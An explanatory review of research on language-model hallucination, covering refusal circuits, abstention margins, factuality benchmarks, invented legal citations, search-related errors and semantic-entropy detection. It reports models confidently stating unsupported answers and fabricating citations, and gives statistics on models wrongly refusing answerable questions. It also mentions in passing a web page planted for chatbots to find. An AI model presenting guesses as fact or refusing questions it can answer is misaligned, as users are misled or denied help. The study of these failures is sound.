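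The researchers traced this reply to a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. A familiar name turns them off. When the prompt named Michael Jordan, features linked to known people and known answers suppressed these features, and the model replied "Basketball".

They tested this explanation by changing the activity directly. Strengthening the "known answer" features during the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Weakening them during the Jordan question sometimes made the model express uncertainty.

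This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact isn't available. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, who is less well known. The "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them enough, the model declined to answer for Karpathy too. A famous person can appear thousands of times in the training text while a particular fact about them appears once or never, and pretraining leaves models prone to errors on such facts.

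The evidence comes from a handful of prompts, and some interventions didn't work as expected. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. The researchers also had to change the activity by much more than it normally varies, which suggests they found only part of the mechanism.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a small model that, unlike Claude, attempts an answer by default. A search of 32,768 features found one that triggers the first word of a refusal but none that triggers a wrong answer. An invented answer in this model looks like an ordinary attempt made without the needed fact. Earlier researchers reported that Google's Gemma 2, like Claude, abstains by default and that recognizing a name suppresses this. Post-training probably explains the difference, since it can make abstention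 more or less common.

### Signals to abstain that arrive too late

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a broader study, examined the choice between answering and abstaining in ten post-trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It mixed answerable questions with three other kinds: questions with no definite answer, questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and multi-step questions with a necessary document removed.

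Before a model produces its first token, it gives every possible token a score. The researchers took the highest-scoring token that would begin an answer, c, and the highest-scoring one that would begin an abstention, such as the start of "Unsure", a. For a question x, the commit-abstain margin is the difference between their scores:

Δ(x) = z_c(x) − z_a(x)

Here z is a token's score. A positive margin means that the answering token is more probable than the abstaining one, and a negative margin means the reverse. On one unanswerable question, a small Qwen model had a margin of 3.25, so the answering token was about 26 times as probable as the abstaining one (e^3.25 ≈ 26). In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained.

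On average, models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to 41% for a small Gemma model. Yet the margin did help distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. Given one of each, the answerable question had the higher margin about 81% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that unsupported answers are a failure of control more than of knowledge, because the model has some internal signal that it should abstain but answers anyway.

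The models also made the opposite mistake about as often, declining 32% of the questions they could have answered. Simply making the models more cautious would therefore lead to fewer wrong answers but more refusals of questions they could answer.

To find where the decision comes from, the researchers used the way these models add up their results. A model has many layers, each containing attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes the information at the current position. Each of these components adds its output to a running total, so the margin can be split into a contribution from each:

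Δ(x) = κ(x) + v₁(x) + v₂(x) + … + v_K(x)

The v terms are the contributions of the K components, and κ (kappa) collects what is left over.

The researchers then gave every component an adjustable gate, a multiplier between 0 and 1. They tuned the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, first while pushing all the gates open and then while pushing them all shut. Most gates moved as pushed. The exceptions belonged to components that mattered to the decision, typically about 5% of the total. Nguyen and colleagues call these components the commit-abstain circuit.

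Components that promote answering usually come earlier in the circuit. Even when a model correctly abstained, the running total favoured an answer for about the first 80% of the layers before turning sharply towards abstention. When it wrongly answered, this correction was too weak or came too late. Moderately strengthening the abstention components cut wrong commitments from about 30% to 20%, but raised false abstentions from 32% to about 42%. Even multiplying their output by 1,000 didn't eliminate wrong commitments, whereas multiplying the output of the answering components by 10 almost eliminated false abstentions.

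The division into two opposing groups is a simplification, though. Removing the answering components mostly made models answer more, although under that division it should have made them abstain more. These components also help separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and without them the margin became much less informative.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small separate network that used the contributions of the circuit's components to decide beforehand whether the model should answer. This raised the share of correct decisions from 69.2% to 81.4% and cut false abstentions from 32% to 12.7%. A similar network using the same number of components from outside the circuit did little better than the original margin, so the circuit does seem to hold extra information. The improvement was smaller, at 6.9 points, on two sets of questions from outside the first network's training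 data.

All of this concerns questions that a model should decline. It does not explain why a model gives a wrong answer to a question that has a correct answer.

### Wrong answers when the right one was available

In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) measured how much probability a model gave to the correct answer to an ordinary trivia question just before it answered wrongly. They tested Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. Because a correct answer can begin in several ways, they added up the probabilities of all the first tokens that could start one.

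In one example, the correct answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. First tokens consistent with it had a total probability of 50%, split among "Saint" (24%), "C" (13%), "St" (12%) and some minor variants. "Mos", the start of "Moscow", had 31%. The software was set to pick the single most probable token, so the model's answer began with "Mos".

Yeom and colleagues call an error a commitment failure if the model assigned a total probability of at least 20% to the beginnings of correct answers. Commitment failures made up 16% of the errors in the smallest post-trained models and 47% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Larger models made fewer errors overall but a greater number of commitment failures. Between the smallest and largest Llama models, wrong answers to 3,000 questions fell from 2,559 to 1,659, while commitment failures rose from 401 to 780.

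These figures probably overstate how often a model had the right answer available. In about 80% of commitment failures, the first token was correct and the answer went wrong later. If the right answer is Adam Smith and the model produces "Adam Levine", "Adam" may have had a high probability because of Levine, not Smith. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish between these explanations. Better evidence comes from errors in which the model gave substantial probability to a correct first token but chose a different one, as with the cathedral. These made up only 3% to 10% of all errors.

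Within this smaller group, the average probability of the wrong first token rose with size in the post-trained models, from 31% to 57% for Qwen and from 33% to 49% for Llama. In the base models, it stayed near 30% at every size. Post-training seems to concentrate probability on one choice, which makes right answers and some wrong ones more decisive.

As a possible remedy, Yeom and colleagues propose combining the different ways of starting the same answer before choosing between answers, but they haven't tested this. It would have led the model to the correct answer about the cathedral. It would help less in large post-trained models, where the correct answer's probability is usually already concentrated on one token and the wrong token has a higher probability.

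### How far do these findings apply to frontier models?

Studies of this kind require access to a model's internal activity, token probabilities or base version, which developers of the most capable models generally don't give outside researchers. Apart from Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the evidence on mechanisms comes from open models with at most 72 billion parameters, many of them far smaller.

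Some of the results hold across model sizes. Nguyen and colleagues found a commit-abstain circuit in all ten of their original models, and their method also improved decisions in two larger ones, with 27 and 35 billion parameters. Commitment failures made up a larger share of errors in larger models, but the models compared also came from different generations, so size may not be the only cause.

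Differences in post-training are a stronger reason for caution. Post-training seems to determine whether a model answers or abstains by default, and each company does it differently. In a pilot on one small closed model, Naboulsi found slightly more fabrication when the prompt asked for a long answer than when it asked for citations, the reverse of the result in the open models. Many frontier models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, so a margin measured before the first token may miss a change that happens during that reasoning.

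Knowing more could sometimes make it harder for a model to decide whether to answer. In a 2025 post for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues use the example of a question in Māori. A small model that has learned no Māori can simply say it doesn't know, while one that has learned some must estimate whether it has learned enough. The negative scores of the four frontier models in February 2026 indicate that they, too, often answered when they should have abstained, but the scores don't show whether the cause was a familiar name, a weak signal to abstain or something researchers have yet to find in smaller models.

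## How often do current models hallucinate?

A hallucination rate is a number of wrong answers divided by a number of questions, and researchers differ on which questions to count. GPT-5-mini's wrong answers on SimpleQA, for example, come to 21% of all the questions, 57% of those it attempted, or 25% of those it did not get right. o4-mini, which rarely abstained, looks worse by every measure, but the gap varies a lot:

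| Wrong answers as a share of | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 77% | 21% |
| Questions attempted | 79% | 57% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 97% | 25% |

Dividing the number of wrong answers by all questions shows how often someone who asks such questions will get a false answer. Dividing it by attempted questions shows how far to trust an answer the model gives. Dividing it by the questions the model did not get right shows how often it gave a wrong answer when it could have abstained. Because GPT-5-mini abstains more often, it looks almost four times as good as o4-mini on this last measure, but more than half of the answers it gave were wrong.

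### AA-Omniscience

The testing company Artificial Analysis uses the last of these denominators in AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual knowledge. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed ambiguous ones. The researchers also tried the questions on models from many companies to check that the questions were hard enough.

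In one question, the models are asked for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" counts as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain as an abstention. The models have no search tools or documents to consult. They are told to answer only if they are confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another language model grades the answers.

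If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstaining replies, then

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

A partially correct answer adds nothing to the net score, and it counts in the hallucination rate just as an abstention would.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already published, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or contained errors. The company warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

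In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* rankings with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so the model gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions. On the 21% it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer about 57% of the time (51% to 63%, allowing for rounding in the published scores) and otherwise declined to answer.

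This arithmetic can be checked against figures that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in September for two earlier models. On the old question set, Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6%. It therefore answered 23.8% of all questions incorrectly (72.6% of the remaining 32.8%), which gives a net score of 43.4. Fable 5, with an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6%, also comes out at 43.4. This is consistent with the company's report that the two models' net scores were level.

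The 12% applies to questions that the researchers selected for difficulty and that a model must answer from memory. It is a poor guide to everyday use, because most people don't ask a chatbot about subjects like coal coke, and many who do would let it search the web.

### What is a low rate worth?

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate in early December, at about 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, was third at 8%. Its name suggests 1.7 billion parameters, whereas Elon Musk said in 2025 that xAI's Grok 4 had 3 trillion. On the old question set, Artificial Analysis at one point listed an even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, with the lowest rate, 1%.

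A small model can achieve a low hallucination rate by hardly ever answering. One that always abstained would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero, which, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, would have placed it fourth of the 36 models they first tested. A low rate also doesn't guarantee that a model is right more often than it is wrong. With a rate of 8% and an accuracy of 5%, a model would give wrong answers to 8% of the 95% of questions it didn't get right, or 7.6% of all questions. At that rate, it would need an accuracy of about 7.4% to give as many right answers as wrong ones.

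A comparison of two Claude models on the old question set shows how much the choice of denominator can matter. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from 2025, had an accuracy of only 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, so it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly. Fable 5.1 gave nearly the same share of wrong answers, 24%, but answered 67% of questions correctly. Haiku looks almost three times as reliable as Fable 5.1 by hallucination rate, but about half as reliable by the share of attempted answers that were wrong, which was more than 50% for Haiku and 25% for Fable 5.1.

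Haiku's tendency to abstain could still be useful in a system that sends a question to a search tool whenever the model declines to answer. Jackson and colleagues suggest this use for models that have little factual knowledge but are good at abstaining when they lack the answer.

Gemini 4 Carbon is harder to judge, because its low rate may not come from ignorance. The three highest net scores, 67, 65 and 64, all belong to Fable 5.2 at different effort settings, so Carbon's is at most 64. Since Carbon gives so few wrong answers, its accuracy is at most about 66%. If its accuracy is 60%, it answers 1.6% of all questions wrongly, compared with 12% for Fable 5.2, and gives 19 fewer correct answers per hundred questions. Carbon would then be the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a right one does good, which could well be true for questions about drug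 doses but probably isn't for trivia.

### The trend since November 2025

When Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark in November 2025, only three models had a net score above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 soon afterwards. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes this mainly to the model's accuracy, which was 14 points higher than that of the previous most accurate model. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 40, seven points above the previous leader (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

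The table shows three Claude models from this period. The shares of wrong answers, and Fable 5.1's net score, follow from the published figures.

| Model | Question set | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | Original | 36% | 31% | 48% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Original | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 | Version 1.1 | 79% | 12% | about 57% | 67 |

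The change of question set probably doesn't explain the last improvement, because most models score lower on version 1.1 than on the original. But the size of the gain is uncertain, since version 1.1 also has fewer faulty questions and uses a different grading model.

Between the first two rows, the share of wrong answers fell while the hallucination rate rose by half. Fable 5.1 answered far more questions correctly and abstained on few of the rest. The rate can rise even if a model gives no more wrong answers. Suppose a model with Fable 5.2's scores learned to answer one more question in every hundred, where it had previously abstained. Its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80% and its wrong answers would stay at 12%, but its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 (57%) to 12/20 (60%).

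This also affects the company's overall ranking of models. Its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests, weights accuracy on AA-Omniscience at 10% and the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate) at 5%. In the example, their combined contribution falls from 10.04 points to 10.00, although the model has learned something and lost nothing. The net score doesn't have this flaw and rises by one.

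Most of the gain in these Claude models' net scores has therefore come from knowledge, with little sign that they abstain more readily when they don't know. Google's models, by contrast, now have a much lower hallucination rate. At launch, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was more than three times Haiku's, which puts it above 78%. A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon's was 4%. The question sets differ, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop. A developer can evidently produce a model that seldom guesses, though the hallucination rate alone doesn't show how many correct answers the model gave up.

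### What developers report about their own models

Developers publish their own factuality results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's method is similar to AA-Omniscience's. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of one of Anthropic's cards, describes three sets of questions that models answered without web search. One set, 100Q-Hard, contains difficult questions that people wrote for the company's internal use. Graders marked each answer correct, incorrect or uncertain, and the main result was the number correct minus the number incorrect.

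Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often on questions of this kind than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower. Artificial Analysis found much the same when it compared Fable 5.1 with Fable 5. Both new models therefore look better or worse than their predecessors depending on whether one counts only correct answers or only incorrect ones.

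Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. None of the three rates above would properly capture this, because a lucky guess stated as fact counts as a correct answer even though it misleads the user about how far to rely on it.

Results like these are useful for comparing successive versions of a model, but less useful for comparing companies, because outsiders can't rerun an internal test and each developer chooses its own questions. Even on a shared test, such as the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues, the hallucination rate depends on which questions are counted. In its initial results there, Gemini 3 Pro hallucinated on 28% of all questions, which was 97% of the questions it failed to get right, and either figure could truthfully be reported as its hallucination rate.

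### Errors about documents the model has been given

Summaries of a supplied text need a different kind of test, because their statements are judged by whether the text supports them, and a single summary can contain dozens of statements. Researchers can measure the error rate per statement or per summary. If 1% of a model's statements are unsupported, each summary has 20 statements, and the errors are independent, then about 18% of the summaries (1 − 0.99²⁰) contain at least one error. Someone who has to sign off each summary needs the rate per summary.

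Artificial Analysis runs two professional benchmarks that judge the whole piece of work. In Harvey LAB-AA, models carry out 120 legal tasks from 24 practice areas, and graders compare each resulting document with the task's source files. A document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

MLCR-AA does something similar with medical records. Its 60 questions cover long, fragmented records of the kind that insurers and healthcare staff review when they assess claims. An answer passes if a majority of three AI judges find that it is complete and doesn't contradict the record. This would catch an answer that gives the wrong date for an operation, but it might miss an invented symptom, because a detail that is absent from the record doesn't necessarily contradict it. The pass rate therefore can't be converted into a hallucination rate in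 the broad sense, which includes such additions.

### Invented citations in court

The best-known record of harm from hallucination in actual use is a list of court cases. In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, lawyers opposing an airline's motion to dismiss an injury claim had used ChatGPT for legal research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

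In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist who teaches in Paris, began collecting court decisions about AI hallucinations in legal filings to find out whether hallucinations were really a problem for the courts. His database had 712 decisions at the end of that year, about 90% of them from 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It had 1,455 by 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by late November, when Robert interviewed him for *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

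The total can only go up, so the number of new cases is more informative. Robert gives 462 new cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the decline. He also thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

The decline may be smaller than it looks. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390. If Charlotin sorts cases by the date of the decision, the remaining 944 are from before 2026. But the database held only 712 cases at the end of 2025, so he would have found more than 230 of the older ones later, and he will probably find more from recent quarters too.

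Even a complete list would give a count of incidents, not a rate. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes cases in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, and some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. A case therefore appears only if someone noticed the error, the court mentioned it, and the decision reached Charlotin. The list probably misses more misdescriptions of real cases than invented cases, which are easy to expose because nobody can find them.

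Differences between countries are also hard to interpret. In October 2026 the database listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026). Charlotin points out that American court records are easier to search, so the 68% share doesn't show that American lawyers are more careless. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate UK tally, which reached 100 that month. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones, so his total and Charlotin's measure slightly different things.

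Nobody knows how many court filings people prepare with AI, so the number caught with invented citations can't be converted into a rate. If courts caught invented citations in 0.1% of a million such filings one year and 0.05% of three million the next, the count would rise from 1,000 to 1,500 even though the rate had halved. A falling count could reflect better models, more careful lawyers, or judges who no longer write about the problem.

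Varun Magesh and colleagues put a set of questions to leading legal research tools, which look up documents before they answer, and checked every response. They reported in 2025 that the tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

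## Does access to search and sources stop hallucination?

Retrieval means fetching documents, from the web or a database, for a model to use in its answer. It greatly reduces hallucination but doesn't stop it. The legal research tools that hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time all used retrieval, though they hallucinated less than GPT-4, the general-purpose model in the comparison. LexisNexis had advertised retrieval as a way to provide "hallucination-free" legal citations, and Thomson Reuters had advertised it as a way to avoid hallucinations altogether. Magesh and Surani (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, describe their study as the first preregistered test of such tools.

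### From a question to a cited answer

Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test of news chatbots that included a question, in Hindi, about what share of the world's merchant mariners are Indian. A BBC Hindi article gave the answer as 7%, but the chatbot answered 10%.

A chatbot with web search first turns the question into a search query, so any mistake in the question can carry over into the query. If someone asks why the Indian share fell last year, for example, the chatbot searches for a fall that may never have happened.

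A search engine then returns pages, or extracts from them. In this case it found an English-language industry site that listed the share as 10–12%. That figure may be correct for another year or another way of counting, but it isn't the one in the article. The search could also have found a page with a made-up figure, perhaps a page somebody planted for chatbots to find.

Software adds the retrieved text to the prompt, and the model writes its answer token by token, as it would without search. The text makes some answers more probable, but the model can still depart from it. Here the model followed the BBC article, but it could have misread 7% as the share of ships' officers or used a figure it had learned in training. If the article had given no figure, the model could have supplied one from memory.

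Finally, the chatbot attaches citations. It could have linked its answer of 10% to the BBC article that says 7%, and a reader who didn't click would have thought the answer well supported.

### Which steps fail most often?

The mariners question comes from *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, a 2026 study by Suzgun, Shen and colleagues. Over two weeks in February 2026, they gave six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions, in six languages, about BBC stories published the same day. The models could not have memorised the answers because their training data ended before the events. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, GPT-5 got 85.0%, and the older, smaller GPT-4o mini got 69.0%.

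With search turned off, accuracy fell from between 89% and 97% to between 51% and 61%. This was still far above the 20% expected from random guessing among five options, so the models could often work out which option was most plausible. The multiple-choice format therefore overstates how well they answer questions. When the test was repeated on one day's questions and the chatbots had to write their own answers, accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%.

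The chatbots gave 1,497 wrong answers in the main test, which the researchers sorted by cause:

| What went wrong | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The search found too little relevant material | 38.8% |
| The search found a related source with different details | 32.7% |
| The model misread its source, or mixed up names, dates or qualifications | 11.1% |
| The model had the right information but answered in an unusable format | 9.2% |
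| The model overrode its source with its own reasoning or prior beliefs | 8.2% |

These shares are approximate because three language models assigned the causes, and all three agreed on only 54.5% of the errors. Suzgun and colleagues conclude that retrieval, not reasoning, is the bottleneck. But the model helps write the query and choose among the results, as they acknowledge, so a better model might also prevent some of the errors in the first two rows.

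The researchers don't regard answers like the one about the mariners as hallucination in the conventional sense, because the model reported what its source said. Search can replace an invented answer with an accurate report of the wrong page. Users may find this kind of error harder to catch, because the page exists and supports the answer.

Questions with a false premise caused many more errors. The researchers took four days' worth of US and Canadian questions and changed one detail in each, such as who had said something. The accuracy of the four frontier models they tested fell from 88–96% to between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4). Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 flagged 59% but answered more questions correctly, because its searches often found the right facts anyway.

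### Real sources that don't support the claim

In the news test, misreading was a minor cause of error, but each question asked for only one fact and supplied the possible answers. Long answers with many citations give a model more chances to go beyond its sources. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested such answers with 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, medicine and academic research, and 200 on programming. Another language model played the user and asked a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, for three answers in all.

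The models had to cite a source for each factual claim. An automated checker searched for the source, read its full text where necessary, and judged whether the source existed and whether it supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination. For example, one model cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA for the claim that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper is real, but it says the test's answers should not change over time.

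To limit costs, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each subject except programming and checked up to five claims per answer. In programming, they used all 200 questions and counted an answer as failed if it contained any invented package, import or function. The first three rows below therefore show shares of claims, the fourth shows shares of whole answers, and the average mixes the two.

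| | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 34% | 36% | 45% | 33% |
| Research | 75% | 53% | 84% | 30% |
| Medicine | 74% | 49% | 86% | 29% |
| Programming | 32% | 16% | 26% | 29% |
| Average | 54% | 38% | 60% | 30% |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. The rate rose with search in one subject for each model, law for GPT-5.2 and programming for Opus, but these increases are small enough to be due to chance. A true statement with the wrong citation also counts as a hallucination in this test, so these figures are not the share of claims that are false.

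On the research questions, Fan and colleagues found that with search, the share of claims with a bad reference fell from 39% to 7% for Opus and from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2. Claims that the cited source didn't support were much more common. With search, their share fell from 84% to 30% for Opus but only from 74% to 52% for GPT-5.2.

Search is better at fixing references than details of findings because a paper's title appears on many web pages, while its detailed findings may appear only in the full text. Much of that text is in PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. Without the full text, a model can identify a paper and roughly what it is about, but has to leave out the details or make them up.

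This may also partly explain why Claude Opus had fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.2. Opus cited encyclopedias more often, and these were easier to read than the research papers GPT-5.2 tended to cite. A specialist might still prefer a citation to the original paper.

Errors also accumulated over a conversation, except in programming, where the questions tended to become narrower. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later. By then they were part of the prompt, and the model could treat them like any other source.

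Most of HalluHard's legal questions come from the earlier test of legal research tools. The newer rates of 33% and 36% count individual claims from general-purpose models, whereas the earlier 17% to 33% counted whole responses from specialised products, so the newer rates don't mean that nothing has improved. As with summaries, the rate per answer is higher than the rate per claim. If a third of claims were unsupported, independently of one another, about 87% of five-claim answers would contain at least one unsupported claim.

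### Answers about the news

The largest study by journalists is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, judged answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, they found a significant issue in 45% of the answers and serious sourcing problems, including missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, in 31%.

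The 45% is therefore not a hallucination rate. The 20% of answers with major accuracy issues is a closer figure, and EBU (2025) says those issues included invented details and outdated information. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, largely because of poor sourcing. An EBU and BBC guide to the errors lists invented links and unverifiable statements about sources.

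The EBU and BBC report signs of progress since a smaller BBC study earlier in 2025. Among the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%.

Gemini came last in the broadcasters' study, yet a Gemini model was the most accurate in the February 2026 news test. Google had released a newer version between the two studies, which also measured different things. The journalists marked answers down for poor sourcing, while the news test scored only whether the chatbot picked the right option. In that test, GPT-5 cited a source in 98% of its answers and came fifth of six for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited one in 85% and came third. Six models are too few to rule out a link between citing and accuracy, but the number of links in an answer is a poor guide to whether it is right.

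In 2026, the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). This is higher than the broadcasters' 20%, but the broadcasters counted only major errors.

### Why obscure, new and disputed facts are harder

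On well-documented subjects, search can bring errors close to zero. OpenAI reports that GPT-5-thinking with browsing had a hallucination rate of about 1% on LongFact and FActScore, two tests that break long answers into separate claims. Fan and colleagues report that the same model with search reached 95% accuracy on SimpleQA, where about 3% of the reference answers are thought to be wrong.

Search finds well-known facts more reliably than obscure ones, partly because a well-known fact appears on many pages and the search needs to find only one of them. Suppose each page stating a fact has a 30% chance of appearing in the results, independently of the others. If 20 pages state the fact, at least one will appear 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.7²⁰). If only one page states it, the search will miss it 70% of the time.

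The news test fits this explanation. Searches that found too little tended to involve local details, such as incidents in a single village. All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, averaging 79% accuracy, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. They could read Hindi well, but for Hindi questions they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news site. Part of the gap arose because BBC Hindi carries more local stories, which are harder in every language. All the queries also ran from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English pages.

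Models are also poor at abstaining on obscure facts. In a separate test with short questions, Fan and colleagues asked models about real but little-known artworks and papers, and about ones the researchers had invented. Models abstained more often on the invented ones. The researchers suggest that the training data contains some information about real but obscure works, which encourages models to guess but is too little for them to guess correctly.

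A search may find few pages about a new event, and early reports are often incomplete or later corrected. When a fact is disputed, the search may find many pages that disagree, and the answer can depend on which one the search engine ranks first. The mariners question was partly a dispute of this sort, since both figures were in circulation and the chatbot gave no sign of having chosen between them.

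### Could an agent check every statement?

People often reply that these results describe chatbots that search too little. An AI agent, which can carry out many steps without supervision, could look up every statement in a draft and remove those it can't support. The usual objection is that this would cost too much.

HalluHard's checker does much the same job, so it gives an idea of the work and money involved. It runs up to five searches for each claim, and after each search it typically opens up to two web pages and one PDF. An answer with 12 claims could require 60 searches and 180 documents, but most claims need fewer because the checker stops when it has enough evidence. Checking ten answers, with about 120 claims, cost about $0.11 in search fees, plus the cost of running a small language model to read the results. Two graduate students needed about ten hours to check a similar set.

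The cost therefore seems a weak objection for a court filing or a medical summary. It is a stronger objection for a chatbot that answers millions of casual questions and whose users expect a reply within seconds.

Accuracy is a more serious limit. The checker agreed with the students' consensus about whether a source supported a claim 88% of the time. Suppose that 30 of 100 claims are unsupported, and that the checker misjudges 12% of both supported and unsupported claims. It would remove about 26 unsupported claims, miss about 4, and wrongly reject about 8 supported ones. Between 5% and 6% of the remaining claims would still be unsupported. That would be much lower than 30%, but a lawyer would still have to read the cases.

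A second search can also lead to the same mistake as the first. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots from different companies often gave similar wrong answers, apparently because their searches favoured the same kinds of pages. An agent that checked the mariners answer by searching in English would probably find the 10–12% figure again and approve it.

Fan and colleagues expect more computation and better reading of sources to reduce unsupported citations, but they consider obscure facts a harder problem, since new ones keep appearing. Jackson and colleagues suggest searching only when the model declines to answer, which would avoid most searches but miss every confident error.

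## Can models be trained to admit uncertainty, and can their errors be caught?

Looking up every statement takes time, and search is least reliable on obscure facts, where models also make many of their errors. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of error that can be detected without an outside source, such as variation between a model's answers or patterns in its internal activity. Others have tried to make models better at judging when to abstain by changing their training, their prompts or how tests are scored. All these methods have drawbacks, usually extra computation or the loss of some correct answers.

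### Asking the same question ten times

When Kalai and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model for a birthday three times, it gave three different dates. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in 2024, turns this kind of variation into a number. The software samples several answers to a question, ten in their main experiments, and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, then

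H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

If all ten answers fall into one group, p₁ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and so H is 0. If they split into groups of five, three and two, then

H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03

The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30. *HalluScan* (2026) divides by this maximum, which gives the 5-3-2 split a score of 0.45 out of 1. A system can then abstain or warn the user when the score exceeds a chosen cut-off.

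Farquhar and colleagues measured how well semantic entropy separates wrong answers from right ones. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.79. Entropy computed on the exact wording averaged 0.69, because it treats a rephrased answer as a different one.

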